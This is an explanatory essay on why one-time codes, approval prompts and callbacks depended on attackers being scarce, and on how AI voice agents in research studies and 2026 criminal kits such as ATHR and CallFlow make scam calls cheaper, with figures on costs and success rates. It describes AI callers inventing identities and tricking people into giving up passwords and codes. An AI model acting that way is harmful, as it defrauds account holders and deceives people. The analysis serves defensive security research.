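# Authentication systems that assume attackers are human and scarce

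## What does it mean for a security check to rely on scarce attackers?

Authentication is how a service, such as a bank, email provider or employer, decides whether the person asking to use an account is the account holder, the person it rightly belongs to. The verifier is whoever or whatever makes that decision, sometimes software and sometimes a member of staff on the telephone. NIST's *Glossary* lists three types of evidence, called factors, that a verifier can ask for: something you know, such as a password; something you have, such as a phone; and something you are, such as a fingerprint. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, writes the authentication rules for US federal agencies.

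An attacker can get past a security check by defeating its mechanism, such as by guessing a password or stealing a phone, or by persuading the account holder to pass it on the attacker's behalf. Many checks in daily use resist the first kind of attack much better than the second. They have protected most people anyway, because persuading someone takes a person's time and few people spend their time on this sort of crime. AI agents may weaken that protection. An agent, here, is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, including holding a conversation, without a person directing each step. How much agents matter for a given check depends on how much its security relied on attackers being scarce.

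### A code that no program can guess

At sign-in, a bank may text a customer a six-digit one-time passcode, which works only once and for a short time. There are a million possible codes, and under the NIST guidelines on authentication (2025), verifiers must disable the method after at most 100 failed attempts in a row. A program that uses all its guesses therefore has about one chance in 10,000 of getting in.

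The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) describes how callers usually take over bank accounts. The caller phones the account holder, claims to work for the bank and mentions suspicious payments. The account holder gives up the password and the code, believing that this will stop the fraud. The caller enters both at the bank's real website, resets the password and wires the money away. From January to late November 2025, the FBI's complaint centre received more than 5,100 complaints of account takeover, with losses above $262 million, or about $51,000 a complaint. Those totals include businesses as well as individuals, and thieves who used fake websites as well as those who phoned.

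The decisive step is a relay, in which the attacker passes a deceived account holder's genuine code or approval to the real service before it expires. NIST does not count any code that a person types in as resistant to relays, because typing a code does not tie it to a particular session. A bank that receives the correct code in time cannot tell who entered it.

Phishing, in NIST's usage, means luring account holders to a counterfeit verifier and tricking them into revealing what the attacker needs to pose as them at the real one. Phishing by voice is called vishing. CISA's *Phishing* (2021), a leaflet from the US cybersecurity agency, distinguishes vishing by its aim of drawing the victim into conversation and building trust. Interactive social engineering is a broader term for deceiving someone through a live exchange, by voice or text, that adapts to what they say. The bank call is both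 phishing and interactive social engineering, but a bulk phishing email is not interactive.

Attackers can also use such an exchange against checks other than one-time passcodes. An approval prompt asks the account holder to confirm a sign-in on a registered device, and a deceived person can tap "yes". A knowledge question asks for a personal fact, such as a first school, that only the account holder is supposed to know. Callback verification confirms a request by phoning the supposed requester on a number obtained independently. Account recovery restores access when the normal means of signing in is lost, and it often ends in a conversation with a help desk, where the attacker must persuade an employee.

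### What an attack has to earn

Textbook security assumes one defender and one determined attacker who will try everything, so the defender has to block everything. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2014) argues that this model can't describe most of the internet's users, who then numbered two billion. Even if there were two million criminals, users would outnumber them a thousand to one. The model also doesn't explain why most people who ignore security advice come to no harm.

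Herley's replacement covers attackers who want money. Such an attacker carries on only if the expected gain exceeds the cost:

E(G) − C > 0

The gain G is the average over all attempts, including failures. The cost C is the total cost of finding the victim, deceiving them, and turning access into spendable money. If C were zero, the condition would rule out no profitable target, and all of them would be under attack all the time, as in the textbook picture. Herley assumed that C is always above zero and called it the main limit on attackers' effort.

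What separates kinds of attack is how C grows with the number of people attacked, N. In a scalable attack the total grows much more slowly than N, so that doubling the audience adds little:

C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N)

Spam and bulk phishing are of this sort. In a targeted attack (Herley's word is "non-scalable") each victim needs separate effort and the cost rises in step:

C(N) ∝ N

Herley classed labour-intensive social engineering as targeted, along with emails written for one particular reader and research into the answers to somebody's security questions. An attack counted as targeted if it involved work on each target or any step that nobody could fully automate. Phone calls involve work on each target, since calling two people for twenty minutes each takes forty minutes. The assumption that attackers are scarce rests entirely on this test, which sorts attacks by what machines could do when Herley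 wrote in 2014, when only a person could hold a conversation.

Herley showed earlier, in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), that an attacker who spends effort on each victim reaches far fewer people than a spammer does and has to make up for it by choosing victims worth much more than average. Wealth is so concentrated that fewer than 2 percent of people in the United States have more than the average. The targeted attacker therefore does best by ignoring nearly everyone else, since each ordinary victim lowers the average take.

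### Finding one person in ten thousand

A target is viable, in Herley's sense, if the deception would work on that person and the attacker could then turn the access into more money than the attempt cost, so a rich person is not necessarily a viable target. Attackers can't observe viability directly and have to infer it from signs such as address, occupation or employer. As with screening for a rare disease, this is hard because true cases are rare and many apparent ones are false.

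Suppose that one person in 10,000 is viable, and that the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed in order to make money. Write d for the share of viable people (1/10,000) and T for the success rate required (1/20). When d is small, Bayes' theorem gives approximately:

P(viable, given the signs) ≈ d × P(signs, if viable) / P(signs, if not viable)

For the left side to reach T, the ratio on the right has to reach T/d, which is 0.05 divided by 0.0001, or 500. The sign must therefore be 500 times more common among viable people than among the rest. A city of a million would have 100 viable people. If all of them show the sign, and so does one in 500 of the others, the attacker's list has roughly 2,100 names, and about one in 20 is viable. With a weaker sign, the calls would lose money.

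A ratio of 500 is hard to achieve. Herley compared it with medical diagnosis, which draws on decades of work and millions of confirmed cases. A mammogram result that points to cancer was about 14.5 times as common in women with cancer as in women without it, and the ratio for diagnosing appendicitis was about 7.8. The attacker starts with no confirmed cases and can collect them only by finding victims, which is the task the cases were meant to help with.

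An attacker with imperfect signs can still make a profit by calling only the few people who look almost certain to be viable, and so never contacts most of the viable targets. In a harder example, where one person in 100,000 is viable and one call in ten must succeed, the ratio rises to 10,000. With Herley's illustrative, fairly good classifier, the attacker would then go after fewer than 1 percent of the viable targets. The other 99 percent would have fallen for the call, and are safe only because they never receive it, not because of their bank's check or their own caution.

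The same arithmetic shows what happens when calls get cheaper. In a companion paper, *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley derived the point at which an attacker can stop choosing and attack everyone. It pays when

d > C / (G + C)

where G now stands for the net gain from one success and C for the cost of one attempt. If 1 percent of people are viable, a success has to bring in 99 times what an attempt costs. Go back to the example with one viable person in 10,000. Needing one success in 20 means that a success is worth 20 attempts. Cut the cost of an attempt by a factor of 100 and leave the rest alone, and one success in 2,000 is enough, so the signs need to be only five times more common among the viable. Cut it by a factor of 500 and the attacker needs no signs at all and can call the whole city.

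That calculation assumes that the check is unchanged and that people are no more gullible than before. It also holds the attacker's gain fixed, which favors the attacker, because thieves still have to get money out of the banking system and that step may not get any cheaper.

"Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?" argues that an absurd opening email saves the swindler labour. Each reply starts a long exchange that a human has to conduct, so the swindler has time for few correspondents who will back out. The absurdity drives off sceptics and leaves the most credulous. A swindler with an AI agent to conduct the exchange would have less reason to be implausible, and people who have learned to spot fraud by its absurdity would lose that cue.

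### How the literature states the assumption

Authentication researchers have long known that they were leaving out the patient attacker. In *What's in a Name?* (2010), Bonneau, Just and Matthews measured how well knowledge questions resist attack, and distinguished two kinds of attacker. A targeted attacker wants a particular person's account and can look that person up, search public records or trick them into revealing the answer. A trawling attacker wants any account, knows nothing about the account holders and guesses the most common answers. "Targeted attacks are powerful but do not scale," they wrote, and they based their measures of strength on the trawling attacker. That was a sensible priority for a service with millions of users in 2010, but their figures for how hard an answer is to guess don't cover an attacker who asks the person for it.

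Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) make a more recent version of this argument in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. They observe that attackers either target a few valuable victims in depth or many low-value victims superficially, and almost never manage both, which is why the average person has had little to fear from a well-resourced adversary. Their model, which is similar to Herley's, values an attack at the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing it. They argue that large language models change the profit per victim, because software can now adapt to each victim after a one-time development cost.

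Carlini and colleagues also tested language models on the research that a targeted attack needs. They ran the models over half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company, to look for passwords. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300, and just under 70 percent of what it flagged was correct. A language model found over 600, and more than 95 percent of what it flagged was correct. The conventional scan cost $1.50 and the models cost $60 to $100, or 40 to 67 cents for each employee. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and the costs reflect prices at the time. Reading stolen mail is a different task from talking to someone, so the result covers only the preparation, which was part of what had made such attacks expensive.

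They also point out that an unreliable model is hard to use where mistakes are costly, but that a criminal's mistakes seldom are. If the model's errors cause a tenth of the attempts to fail, the attacker loses a tenth of the income. The clumsiness of automated deception should therefore give defenders little comfort, because when attempts are cheap, an attacker needs only a low success rate.

*The End of Trust* (Zafar, Nemecek and Ayday, 2026) makes the boldest claim, arguing that much ordinary security practice depended on a tradeoff between fidelity and scale. A deception could be convincing or reach many people, but not both, because making it convincing took too much labour. In their view, filters were built on the assumption that sophisticated attacks would be rare, and training courses taught staff to notice inconsistencies because flawless deception took too long to produce in bulk.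 Callback procedures worked, they argue, because defeating one cost most attackers more than they could expect to make from it. They conclude that agents have ended the tradeoff, since the cost of researching and targeting one more victim approaches zero.

Zafar and colleagues call the constraint "unacknowledged", which is a little unfair to the researchers who had put it in writing by 2010. The word better describes the services that kept using knowledge questions and text-message codes without recording that these depended on the price of labour. Zafar and colleagues also argue that the tradeoff is gone, because each stage of a scam feeds the next without a person in between. That conclusion depends on the price and quality of the automated conversation.

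### Google's figures from 2018

The best measurement of how the assumption that attackers are scarce works in practice predates conversational agents. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019), a study by Google and New York University, examined what happened when Google stopped a suspicious sign-in and asked for further proof. The researchers started from known attacks between February and May 2018 and sorted the attackers by the effort behind them.

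The bot sample consisted of 300,000 challenges from sign-in attempts that Google's detection system had flagged as automated. For phishing, the researchers took 400,000 accounts whose working passwords thieves had stolen, looked for sign-ins that shared an attacker's tools or resources, and found 50,867 challenges. The targeted sample consisted of 453 challenges from 214 accounts that Google had identified as victims of targeted attacks. The researchers counted a challenge as successful whenever the hijacker did not pass it. The percentages follow, with margins of error at 95 percent confidence.

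| Check | Automated bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | 100 ± 1 | 96 ± 1 | 76 ± 6 |
| Approval prompt on a registered device | 100 ± 1 | 99 ± 1 | 90 ± 9 |
| Code from an authenticator app | 100 ± 3 | 94 ± 7 | too few cases |
| Stating the phone number on file | 100 ± 16 | 26 ± 1 | 50 ± 20 |
| Stating the last sign-in location | 100 ± 28 | 10 ± 2 | too few cases |
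| Hardware security key | 100 ± 25 | 100 ± 28 | too few cases |

In the first two rows, protection falls as the attacker's effort rises. Text-message codes stopped every bot in the sample but let through 4 percent of phishing attempts and 24 percent of targeted ones. Approval prompts also stopped every bot, and let through 1 percent of phishing attempts and 10 percent of targeted ones. Doerfler and colleagues suggest that prompts did better because they can show the account holder the location and device of the sign-in, while a text message delivers only a code. If bulk phishers had succeeded as often as targeted attackers, they would have beaten text-message codes six times as often and prompts ten times as often.

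The targeted column has only 453 challenges, spread over several kinds of check, so its margins are wide, although the gap between text messages and prompts is larger than chance would easily produce. The phone-number row breaks the pattern because targeted attackers did worse there than phishers, but its margin of 20 points either way makes this weak evidence. Google's system gave each hijacker the strongest challenge the account allowed, so the rows describe different sorts of account. The groups are samples, so their sizes do not measure how rare targeted attacks were.

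An attack counts as "prevented" whether the hijacker tried the challenge and failed, gave up, or skipped it to look for an easier one. Phishers skipped 38 percent of the text-message challenges, and targeted attackers skipped 12 percent. The 96 percent therefore partly reflects the strength of the code and partly reflects phishers who had many other accounts to try and did not think this one worth the trouble. Even the targeted attackers who failed gave up after at most 12 challenges. Doerfler and colleagues attribute the targeted attackers' better results to superior tools and more time for each victim, and their data cannot separate these two factors, of which an agent most directly supplies time.

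Later figures fit the idea that most attackers make little effort. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), a Microsoft study, examined 7,861 accounts that had a second factor and whose leaked passwords attackers were known to have tried in 2022. The second factor stopped 98.6 percent of the attacks. Text-message codes failed in 1.66 percent of cases, compared with 0.97 percent for notifications in Microsoft's authenticator app. Unlike Google's study, this one did not sort attackers by effort, so its figures are averages over all of them and would not hold if the mix of attackers changed.

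Some attacks had already come to need fewer people without modern AI. Police in the Netherlands and Britain spent three years pursuing the people behind JokerOTP, a bot that phoned victims automatically, warned them that criminals were trying to get into their accounts and asked them to enter their passcode. The Record's *Dutch police arrest 21-year-old for alleged involvement in JokerOTP password stealer* (2026) reported the third arrest. British police counted more than 28,000 uses in 13 countries over two years and at least $10 million stolen, or around $360 a use. As police describe it, the bot only delivered a warning and a request. A person would have been needed to deal with a victim who hesitated or asked a question, so the supply of such people still limited these attacks.

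### Two questions to put to any check

The first question is whether a deceived person can hand over what the check asks for. The answer for each method is definite, because it depends on what the method outputs and not on the attacker's skill or the victim's care. NIST's definition of phishing resistance requires a method to work "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the person trying to sign in. If the account holder is tricked into using a phishing-resistant method at a false service, its output is useless at the real one. Examples are the security key in Google's table and the passkey, a cryptographic key pair whose signature is tied to the address of the genuine site. Neither gives the user anything to read out over the phone. Targeted attackers in the Google sample faced security keys only twice and failed both times. Two cases prove little, but the design of the keys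 is a separate reason to expect that result.

If a deceived person can hand over the answer, the second question is whether the effort of asking was the only barrier. A bank that requires customers to visit a branch in person creates an obstacle for attackers that remains even when conversations take little effort. Holding a large transfer for two days gives the customer time to reconsider. The six-digit code has very little protection of this kind. The thief also needs the password, but the callers the FBI described got both in the same conversation.

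## How cheap and convincing are automated scam calls?

In the FBI's account of bank fraud, the thief does several jobs in one phone call: dialling, listening, answering whatever the account holder says, speaking in a believable voice, and relaying the password and code to the bank. Software agents can make attackers plentiful only if they do these jobs well enough and for less than a person costs. Researchers have been testing both conditions since 2024, and by 2026 criminals were selling software that does the talking.

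### The parts of an automated call

Four components can replace the human caller, and attackers can buy all of them as ordinary commercial services. A telephony service supplies a phone number, places the call and carries the sound in both directions. Speech recognition turns the victim's words into text. A language model generates a reply from that text, the conversation so far and a description of the role to play. Speech synthesis turns the reply into a voice. This repeats until one side hangs up. People still choose the targets and the story, but they don't have to be on the call.

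Earlier automated callers such as JokerOTP could not answer a victim's questions, but a caller that uses a language model can. Researchers in Lisbon built one such system, ViKing, from off-the-shelf services and first described it in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024). When a participant in a test call asked for the caller's full name and email address, the model made up an executive, a company and an address. But when another participant asked whether the caller knew the chief executive's name, the model invented one, and the participant ended the call.

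ViKing had more trouble with timing than with wording. In a quarter of its calls, the average silence before a reply was longer than 2.1 seconds, and the system sometimes mistook a pause for the end of a sentence and talked over the other person. Newer models take in and produce speech directly, without converting it to text and back, which removes some of the delay.

### What listeners say they would do

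*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, July 2026) reports a survey experiment with 4,100 US adults. Each participant heard a recording of one scam call or read a transcript, then rated the caller and said whether they would do what the caller asked. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of 37 versions of five stories: trouble with a Mastercard account, trouble with a Gmail account, a request for a donation, a story involving the police and a grandmother, and a sister in distress. The AI voices came from six systems (Llama Full Duplex, Sesame, Gemini, OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, Play.AI and ElevenLabs), and human voices were the baseline. The researchers also conducted twelve longer interviews about people's reasons.

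Across the five stories, 16.5 percent of participants said that they would comply or were unsure. The figure was 36 percent for the sister in distress, whose voice was an AI clone. The odds of compliance were about three times as high for the donation and police stories as for the Mastercard call, and 5.3 times as high for the sister. The Gmail call did no better than the Mastercard call. If those odds are simple comparisons, compliance with the Mastercard call was roughly 10 percent. The two stories that most resemble an attempt to take over an account therefore worked least well, and the 36 percent figure comes from a different kind of fraud, in which a frightened relative is asked to help.

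The strongest predictor of compliance that the researchers measured was how persuasive participants found the caller, whether or not they believed the voice was human. Participants were also poor at telling AI voices from human ones. They correctly labelled AI voices 70 percent of the time but human voices only 24 to 46 percent of the time, because they called most voices artificial. Frequent AI users did no better than people who never used it. Advice to listen for a robotic voice therefore offers little protection, since it depends on a skill most people lack and the voice mattered less than how persuasive the caller was.

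Listeners also rated Sesame, one of the best voices, as human-like as a real person in neutral speech, and its ratings in the scam calls equalled or slightly exceeded those of the human callers. Heiding and colleagues found no sign that the machines used a new form of persuasion. They think the present danger comes from the economics of automation, because software that is about as good as an ordinary scammer can make many more calls.

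The study measured intentions, so nobody lost money or gave up a password, and the total includes people who were only unsure. People who know a recording is part of a study may be braver or more careless than they would be on a real call, and it is hard to say which effect is larger. The study also leaves out people who would never have answered the phone.

In an earlier experiment that did record behaviour, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) emailed 101 participants one of four kinds of message (*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*). Twelve percent clicked the link in an ordinary control message, compared with 54 percent for messages by human experts and 54 percent for messages that software had researched and written without help. When a person revised the software's messages, the figure rose only to 56 percent. The groups held about 25 people each,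 and someone who clicks a link may not go on to hand over a password, but the software did about as well as people, which agrees with the voice result.

### When people answer the phone

The survey used recordings, so listeners could not ask questions and the caller could not respond to what they said. ViKing's experiment used live calls, which allowed both. In *Sounds Vishy*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) paid 240 volunteers to play a secretary at an invented company. Each had a sheet of public and confidential company information and took three calls from ViKing. Two were harmless, but in the third the caller tried to obtain the chief executive's private number, the secretary's password or the secretary's social security number. The researchers did not mention that the callers were software, and they gave each group of 60 a stronger warning than the last.

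| What the researchers told participants | Gave up the information |
|---|---|
| Behave professionally | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Do not give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| The same, with examples such as passwords | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| The same, with a video and news of phone scams aimed at the company | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The warnings helped, but a third of the best-warned group still gave the information away. Of the 116 people who did not disclose it, 48 never refused outright. They offered to transfer the call to a colleague or asked for the request by email, and the software hung up. A more persistent caller might have persuaded some of them, although the developers had limited ViKing's persistence after early versions produced long, expensive calls.

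The absolute figures are probably higher than they would be in real life, because the passwords were fictitious, a secretary's job is to be helpful, and nobody had anything to lose. The decline from the first group to the last is more reliable, because all four groups shared those conditions.

Figueiredo and colleagues gave their participants two questionnaires about whether the callers seemed authentic. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a later study of how people hear synthetic voices, is therefore not quite fair to them when it criticises this line of work for ignoring the question. After learning that the callers were AI, 82 percent said that they had suspected it at once or after a few exchanges. Since 52 percent of all participants gave up the information, at least a third must have done so despite early suspicions, if they remembered correctly. Some of the reported suspicion may be hindsight,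 but the result fits the later finding that a caller can sound artificial and still succeed.

Figueiredo and colleagues also hired a professional ethical hacker to phone 20 participants who had received the strongest warning and ask for the social security number. Ten gave it, compared with eight of 20 when ViKing made the call. The difference is not statistically significant, but a sample this small could reliably detect only a large gap. The result suggests that the software performed in the same range as a professional.

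### The thief's other job

A code stolen by phone is useless unless someone uses it before it expires. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) tested whether one agent could talk to a victim and operate a website during the call. They connected GPT-4o, a voice model, to a web browser and tried five scams on real services, five times each. A researcher played the victim and believed whatever the agent said, so the experiment measured whether the agent could carry out the steps of a scam, not whether it could persuade someone.

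The agent succeeded in 9 of 25 attempts, or 36 percent. It did best at stealing Gmail credentials, succeeding in three of five attempts. The hardest task was to get into a Bank of America account protected by two-factor authentication and transfer money out. That worked once in five attempts, and took 26 browser actions and about three minutes. Many failures happened because the agent misheard a username or password, and others because it couldn't navigate a complicated website. Fang and colleagues expected later agents to improve on both and described their results as a lower bound.

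The reported average cost of 65 cents per successful run excludes the cost of failed runs. A successful bank transfer cost $2.51. If a failed one costs as much and one attempt in five succeeds, each success costs about $12.50. Most of the cost in this test came from feeding the text of the bank's web pages to the model, which was much more expensive than talking to the victim.

In *ScamAgents*, Badhe (2025) gave scam software a plan and a memory so that it could pursue its aim over many turns and change course when the victim expressed doubt. The conversations took place in text, and the victims were scripted programs that were compliant, sceptical or cautious. Five human raters compared 50 of these dialogues with 50 transcripts of real scam calls. On a five-point scale, the software's dialogues scored 3.4 for plausibility and 3.6 for persuasiveness, while the real calls scored 3.6 and 3.9.

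Badhe also reports that the agent completed the scam in 43 to 74 percent of runs, depending on the model and the story. Those rates are hard to trust because Badhe describes 20 runs for each combination, which can only produce multiples of 5 percent, yet the table contains figures such as 59 and 43. Even if the rates were accurate, success against a scripted victim would be weak evidence of success against a human one. The realism ratings are more useful.

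### What a call has to earn

For a single call, with p for the chance of success, G for the gain from a success and c for the cost, Herley's condition for a profitable attack becomes

p × G > c

ViKing's 240 scam calls lasted 109 seconds on average and cost 38.5 cents each, or about $12.70 per hour of talk. The synthetic voice accounted for nearly 28 of the 38.5 cents. At the experiment's success rates, each success cost between 50 cents and $1.16. Those rates come from role-players, so it makes more sense to calculate how far the success rate could fall before the attacker lost money.

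If a scammer gains $100 from each successful call, ViKing breaks even when one call in 260 succeeds. The $100 is a cautious assumption, since the average loss in the FBI's complaints is $51,000. A human caller's cost is the wage for the time the call takes. The table uses wages of $20 an hour, a round figure for the United States, and $2 an hour, which Heiding gave in an online comment as an example of what a worker in the Philippines might earn.

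| Caller | Cost of a 109-second call | Success rate needed at $100 each |
|---|---|---|
| ViKing | $0.39 | 1 in 260 |
| Person at $20 an hour, talking all the time | $0.61 | 1 in 165 |
| Person at $20 an hour, talking a third of the time | $1.82 | 1 in 55 |
| Person at $2 an hour, talking all the time | $0.06 | 1 in 1,650 |
| Person at $2 an hour, talking a third of the time | $0.18 | 1 in 550 |

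The share of time spent talking matters because human callers are paid between calls too, while nearly all of ViKing's costs arise during calls. ViKing is one and a half to five times cheaper than a caller on an American wage. It is more expensive than a caller paid $2 an hour, even one who is idle for most of the day. The table assumes that both succeed equally often. If people succeed a quarter more often, as the ethical hacker did, they can cost a quarter more per call for the same cost per success.

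Heiding and colleagues also estimate that automated scam calls can make money, but less of it. In their model, a human caller at US wages loses $27 an hour. Calls that use Llama, OpenAI's voices or Play.AI also lose money, while those that use Gemini, Sesame or ElevenLabs earn between $1 and $3 an hour. ViKing would clear about $20 an hour if one call in 100 brought in $100, so Heiding and colleagues must have assumed smaller or rarer gains, or more expensive calls. "Viable" therefore means close to breaking even, and a modest change in prices or in people's caution could switch any of the six systems between profit and loss. Heiding commented that the $2 worker would still be more profitable than the AI voices, but that this would probably change in the coming years. Heiding added that for email phishing, AI already costs less than scammers in poorer countries.

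The comparison so far covers only running costs. Heiding and colleagues estimate that developing a calling system takes 260 hours of an engineer's time, which costs about $16,120. On one phone line running day and night, the three profitable systems would take between 226 and 655 days to earn that back. But an attacker can run the same software on many lines. With 30 lines at the same profit per line, it would take between 8 and 22 days.

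Software and human callers differ most at that scale. In the imaginary city of a million, 100 people would fall for the call and have money the attacker could get at. Calling everyone for 109 seconds would take about 30,000 hours of talk. Human callers who talk for a third of their working day would need 91,000 paid hours, or about 44 years of full-time work for one person. At $2 an hour that would cost only $182,000, but someone would have to recruit, train and supervise the callers, and trust them not to go to the police. ViKing would cost $385,000 and could finish in six weeks of continuous calling on 30 lines. To cover that, the attacker would have to take an average of $3,850 from each of the 100 victims. The actual cost would be lower, since most people would hang up early.

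Automated scam calls are still not a scalable attack by Herley's definition, because twice as many calls cost twice as much. ViKing's cost of 38.5 cents was far more than that of a spam email, so it did not yet support Zafar and colleagues' claim that the cost of one more victim approaches zero. But scammers no longer need to find another person to hold each additional conversation. The prices are also old, since ViKing ran on a language model from late 2023. Its most expensive component was a synthetic voice, which several companies now sell.

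### Services on sale in 2026

Two security companies have described criminal services that include an AI caller. Both sell protection against such attacks and have a commercial reason to make them sound formidable, so it helps to distinguish what the companies observed from what the criminals advertise.

Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (April 2026) describes ATHR, a voice-phishing tool whose sellers ask $4,000 plus 10 percent of the buyer's profits. The buyer sends emails that look like security alerts but contain a phone number instead of a link, so email filters have little to detect. When a recipient calls, a person or an AI agent answers, describes a made-up problem with the recipient's account and then asks for a six-digit verification code. Fake sign-in pages for eight brands, including Google, Microsoft and Coinbase, collect passwords. According to Abnormal AI, one operator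 can run campaigns against several brands at once without hiring trained callers.

With the email, the attacker also pays only for conversations with people who chose to ring the number and already half believe the story. ATHR's emails can be plausible, unlike the Nigerian swindler's, because its software can talk cheaply to callers who later back out.

Abnormal AI published pictures of the control screens, which show a ten-part script for the AI agent, stolen email addresses and passwords with the time each was captured, and a dashboard with 243 interactions and 12 active sessions. The pictures are good evidence that the product exists and that somebody was using it. Abnormal AI does not say how it obtained them, how many of the 243 interactions the AI agent handled or whether any victim lost money. The product also includes a workspace for human operators, with a queue of waiting calls,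 so its makers evidently expect people to keep answering some calls.

The $4,000 price is about a quarter of what Heiding and colleagues estimated for building a system from scratch. At the highest hourly profit in their model, a buyer who kept one line busy would recover the price in about two months, after the sellers took their 10 percent. Criminals who couldn't write the software themselves can now rent it, which may matter more than the saving.

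The second service, CallFlow, came to light in an investigation of Balonx, a kit rented out by the week for defrauding customers of Mexican banks. Group-IB, a cybersecurity company, learned how it worked from code that Balonx's operator had left exposed, and KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026) relayed the findings in September. CallFlow has the same four parts as ViKing. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes the dialogue, OpenAI's Whisper transcribes the victim's speech, ElevenLabs supplies the voice of a bank representative called Carolina, and ordinary call-centre software places the calls. It allows 30 calls at once by default.

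Group-IB's investigators also reached CallFlow's control panel, where they found campaigns aimed at several banks. They also found a database of phone numbers connected with one of them, which they took to be the main call list. They don't report how many calls CallFlow made, its success rate, or any victims. The more than 1,100 victims in their report were victims of Balonx's web pages, where a human operator relays each code to the real bank.

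Some of Group-IB's claims go further than this evidence. Its report concludes by describing one operator running hundreds of simultaneous calls, but the figure in the code is 30, although the software can work with several phone connections. Group-IB also says that most victims could not tell Carolina from a human, but it describes no test, and most of ViKing's participants said they had noticed that they were not talking to a human. CallFlow's managers can secretly listen to calls in progress.

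## If calls cost almost nothing, what still limits fraud?

Software can now hold a scam conversation, but neither of the companies that found such software on sale in 2026 reported any money stolen by a software caller. A sceptic would expect this and argue that talking was never the expensive part of fraud. On this view, thieves struggle to turn access into cash, the largest thefts need only one skilled caller, and gangs that want a thousand callers can already hire or coerce them for very little.

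### Getting the money out

Herley made the first of these arguments in 2014 under the heading "Access ≠ Dollars". Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. A thief therefore needs a money mule, a person who accepts the reversible transfer and sends the money on by a route that nobody can reverse, such as Western Union. Mules often don't know that they are working for thieves. After one or two uses, the mule's transactions start to bounce. That puts a ceiling on a gang's output:

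completed thefts ≤ uses per mule × number of mules

Fraud is still limited by the supply of mules, the people who move stolen money through their own accounts. A gang with 50 mules, each good for two transfers, can complete 100 thefts whether its software makes ten thousand calls or a million. The extra calls still do harm because they let the gang pick the 100 richest accounts from a larger set, but they don't increase the number of thefts. Herley attributed the low price of stolen bank logins, fractions of a penny per dollar in the account, to the shortage of mules.

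Garg and Dev (2024) make a similar point in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, using the economics of supply chains. When separate criminals provide the stages of an attack, the least reliable stage determines whether it works, so a gang that is short of money mules gains little from better callers.

Since 2014, criminals have come to rely on ways of moving stolen money that need fewer mules. The FBI's complaint centre recorded $20.877 billion in losses for 2025, and 54 percent of that involved cryptocurrency, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions* (2026). No bank can reverse a cryptocurrency payment. Victims can also do the mule's job themselves by putting cash into a machine that sells Bitcoin. Reported losses through these machines rose from $246 million in 2024 to $389 million in 2025, or about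 $30,000 per complaint, according to CU Times' *New FBI report shows internet crimes continued to soar in 2025* (2026). Gift cards serve the same purpose. The finance writer Patrick McKenzie points out in the podcast *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc.* that a product able to move $500 can move $50,000 if the victim buys it a hundred times, and that card companies are bad at noticing.

These exits mostly serve scams in which the victim makes the payment. Someone who has taken over a bank account still has to get the money out of the bank. Victims reported losses to the FBI of about $262 million from account takeover in nearly eleven months of 2025, and $7.2 billion from cryptocurrency investment fraud over the full year. That gap is consistent with Herley's argument, but it may also reflect the fact that investment scams run for months and can take a victim's life savings.

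Low-cost calls could also make mules less scarce, because scammers recruit them by talking to them. McKenzie describes scammers who return to people they have already robbed, pose as the investigator on the case and offer them work from home. The work is forwarding money and keeping perhaps 10 percent. Calling past victims is already a large business. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites more than 10,500 complaints to the FBI in 2025 about people who offered to recover lost money and stole more, with losses of about $1.4 billion. An agent could make those calls as easily as any others. Each recruit would still need a bank account in a real name and would be useful only briefly.

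### One call to Odido

Extortion does not require attackers to transfer money out of anyone's bank account. In February 2026, hackers broke into Odido, a Dutch telecoms company, after a man phoned its customer service department and claimed to work in IT. According to the police account in Hart van Nederland's *Herken jij deze stem?* (2026), he used so much internal terminology that the employee believed she was talking to a colleague. He said a problem needed fixing and led her to a copy of the company's sign-in page, where she entered her username and password. She then handed over the verification code.

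The login gave access to the records of more than six million people. A group called ShinyHunters demanded €1 million, or about 17 cents a customer. Odido refused, and the group published the data (Darroch, 2026, *Police believe Dutch gang was behind Odido mass data hack*). Have I Been Pwned's *Odido Data Breach* lists bank account numbers, dates of birth, customer service notes and passport numbers among the contents.

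Troy Hunt, the security researcher who runs Have I Been Pwned, described the method as "No AI, just a telephone and an old-school phishing page." Whittaker (2026) quotes him in *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data* and adds that the top voice-phishing hackers do not use AI. Whittaker also names Google, Cisco, Charter and RingCentral as victims of similar attacks. Stan Duijf, a cybercrime specialist with the Dutch police, told a broadcaster that the police could never completely rule out AI, but that everything pointed to a Dutchman. In September the police released the recording in the hope that somebody would recognise the voice.

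The price of a call hardly matters in thefts of this kind. An hour of a skilled caller's time costs little compared with a possible €1 million, and the caller's knowledge of the company's jargon is worth more than the hour. Data extortion is also an uncertain way to make money. The group that stole Odido's records did not get the ransom it asked for because Odido refused to pay.

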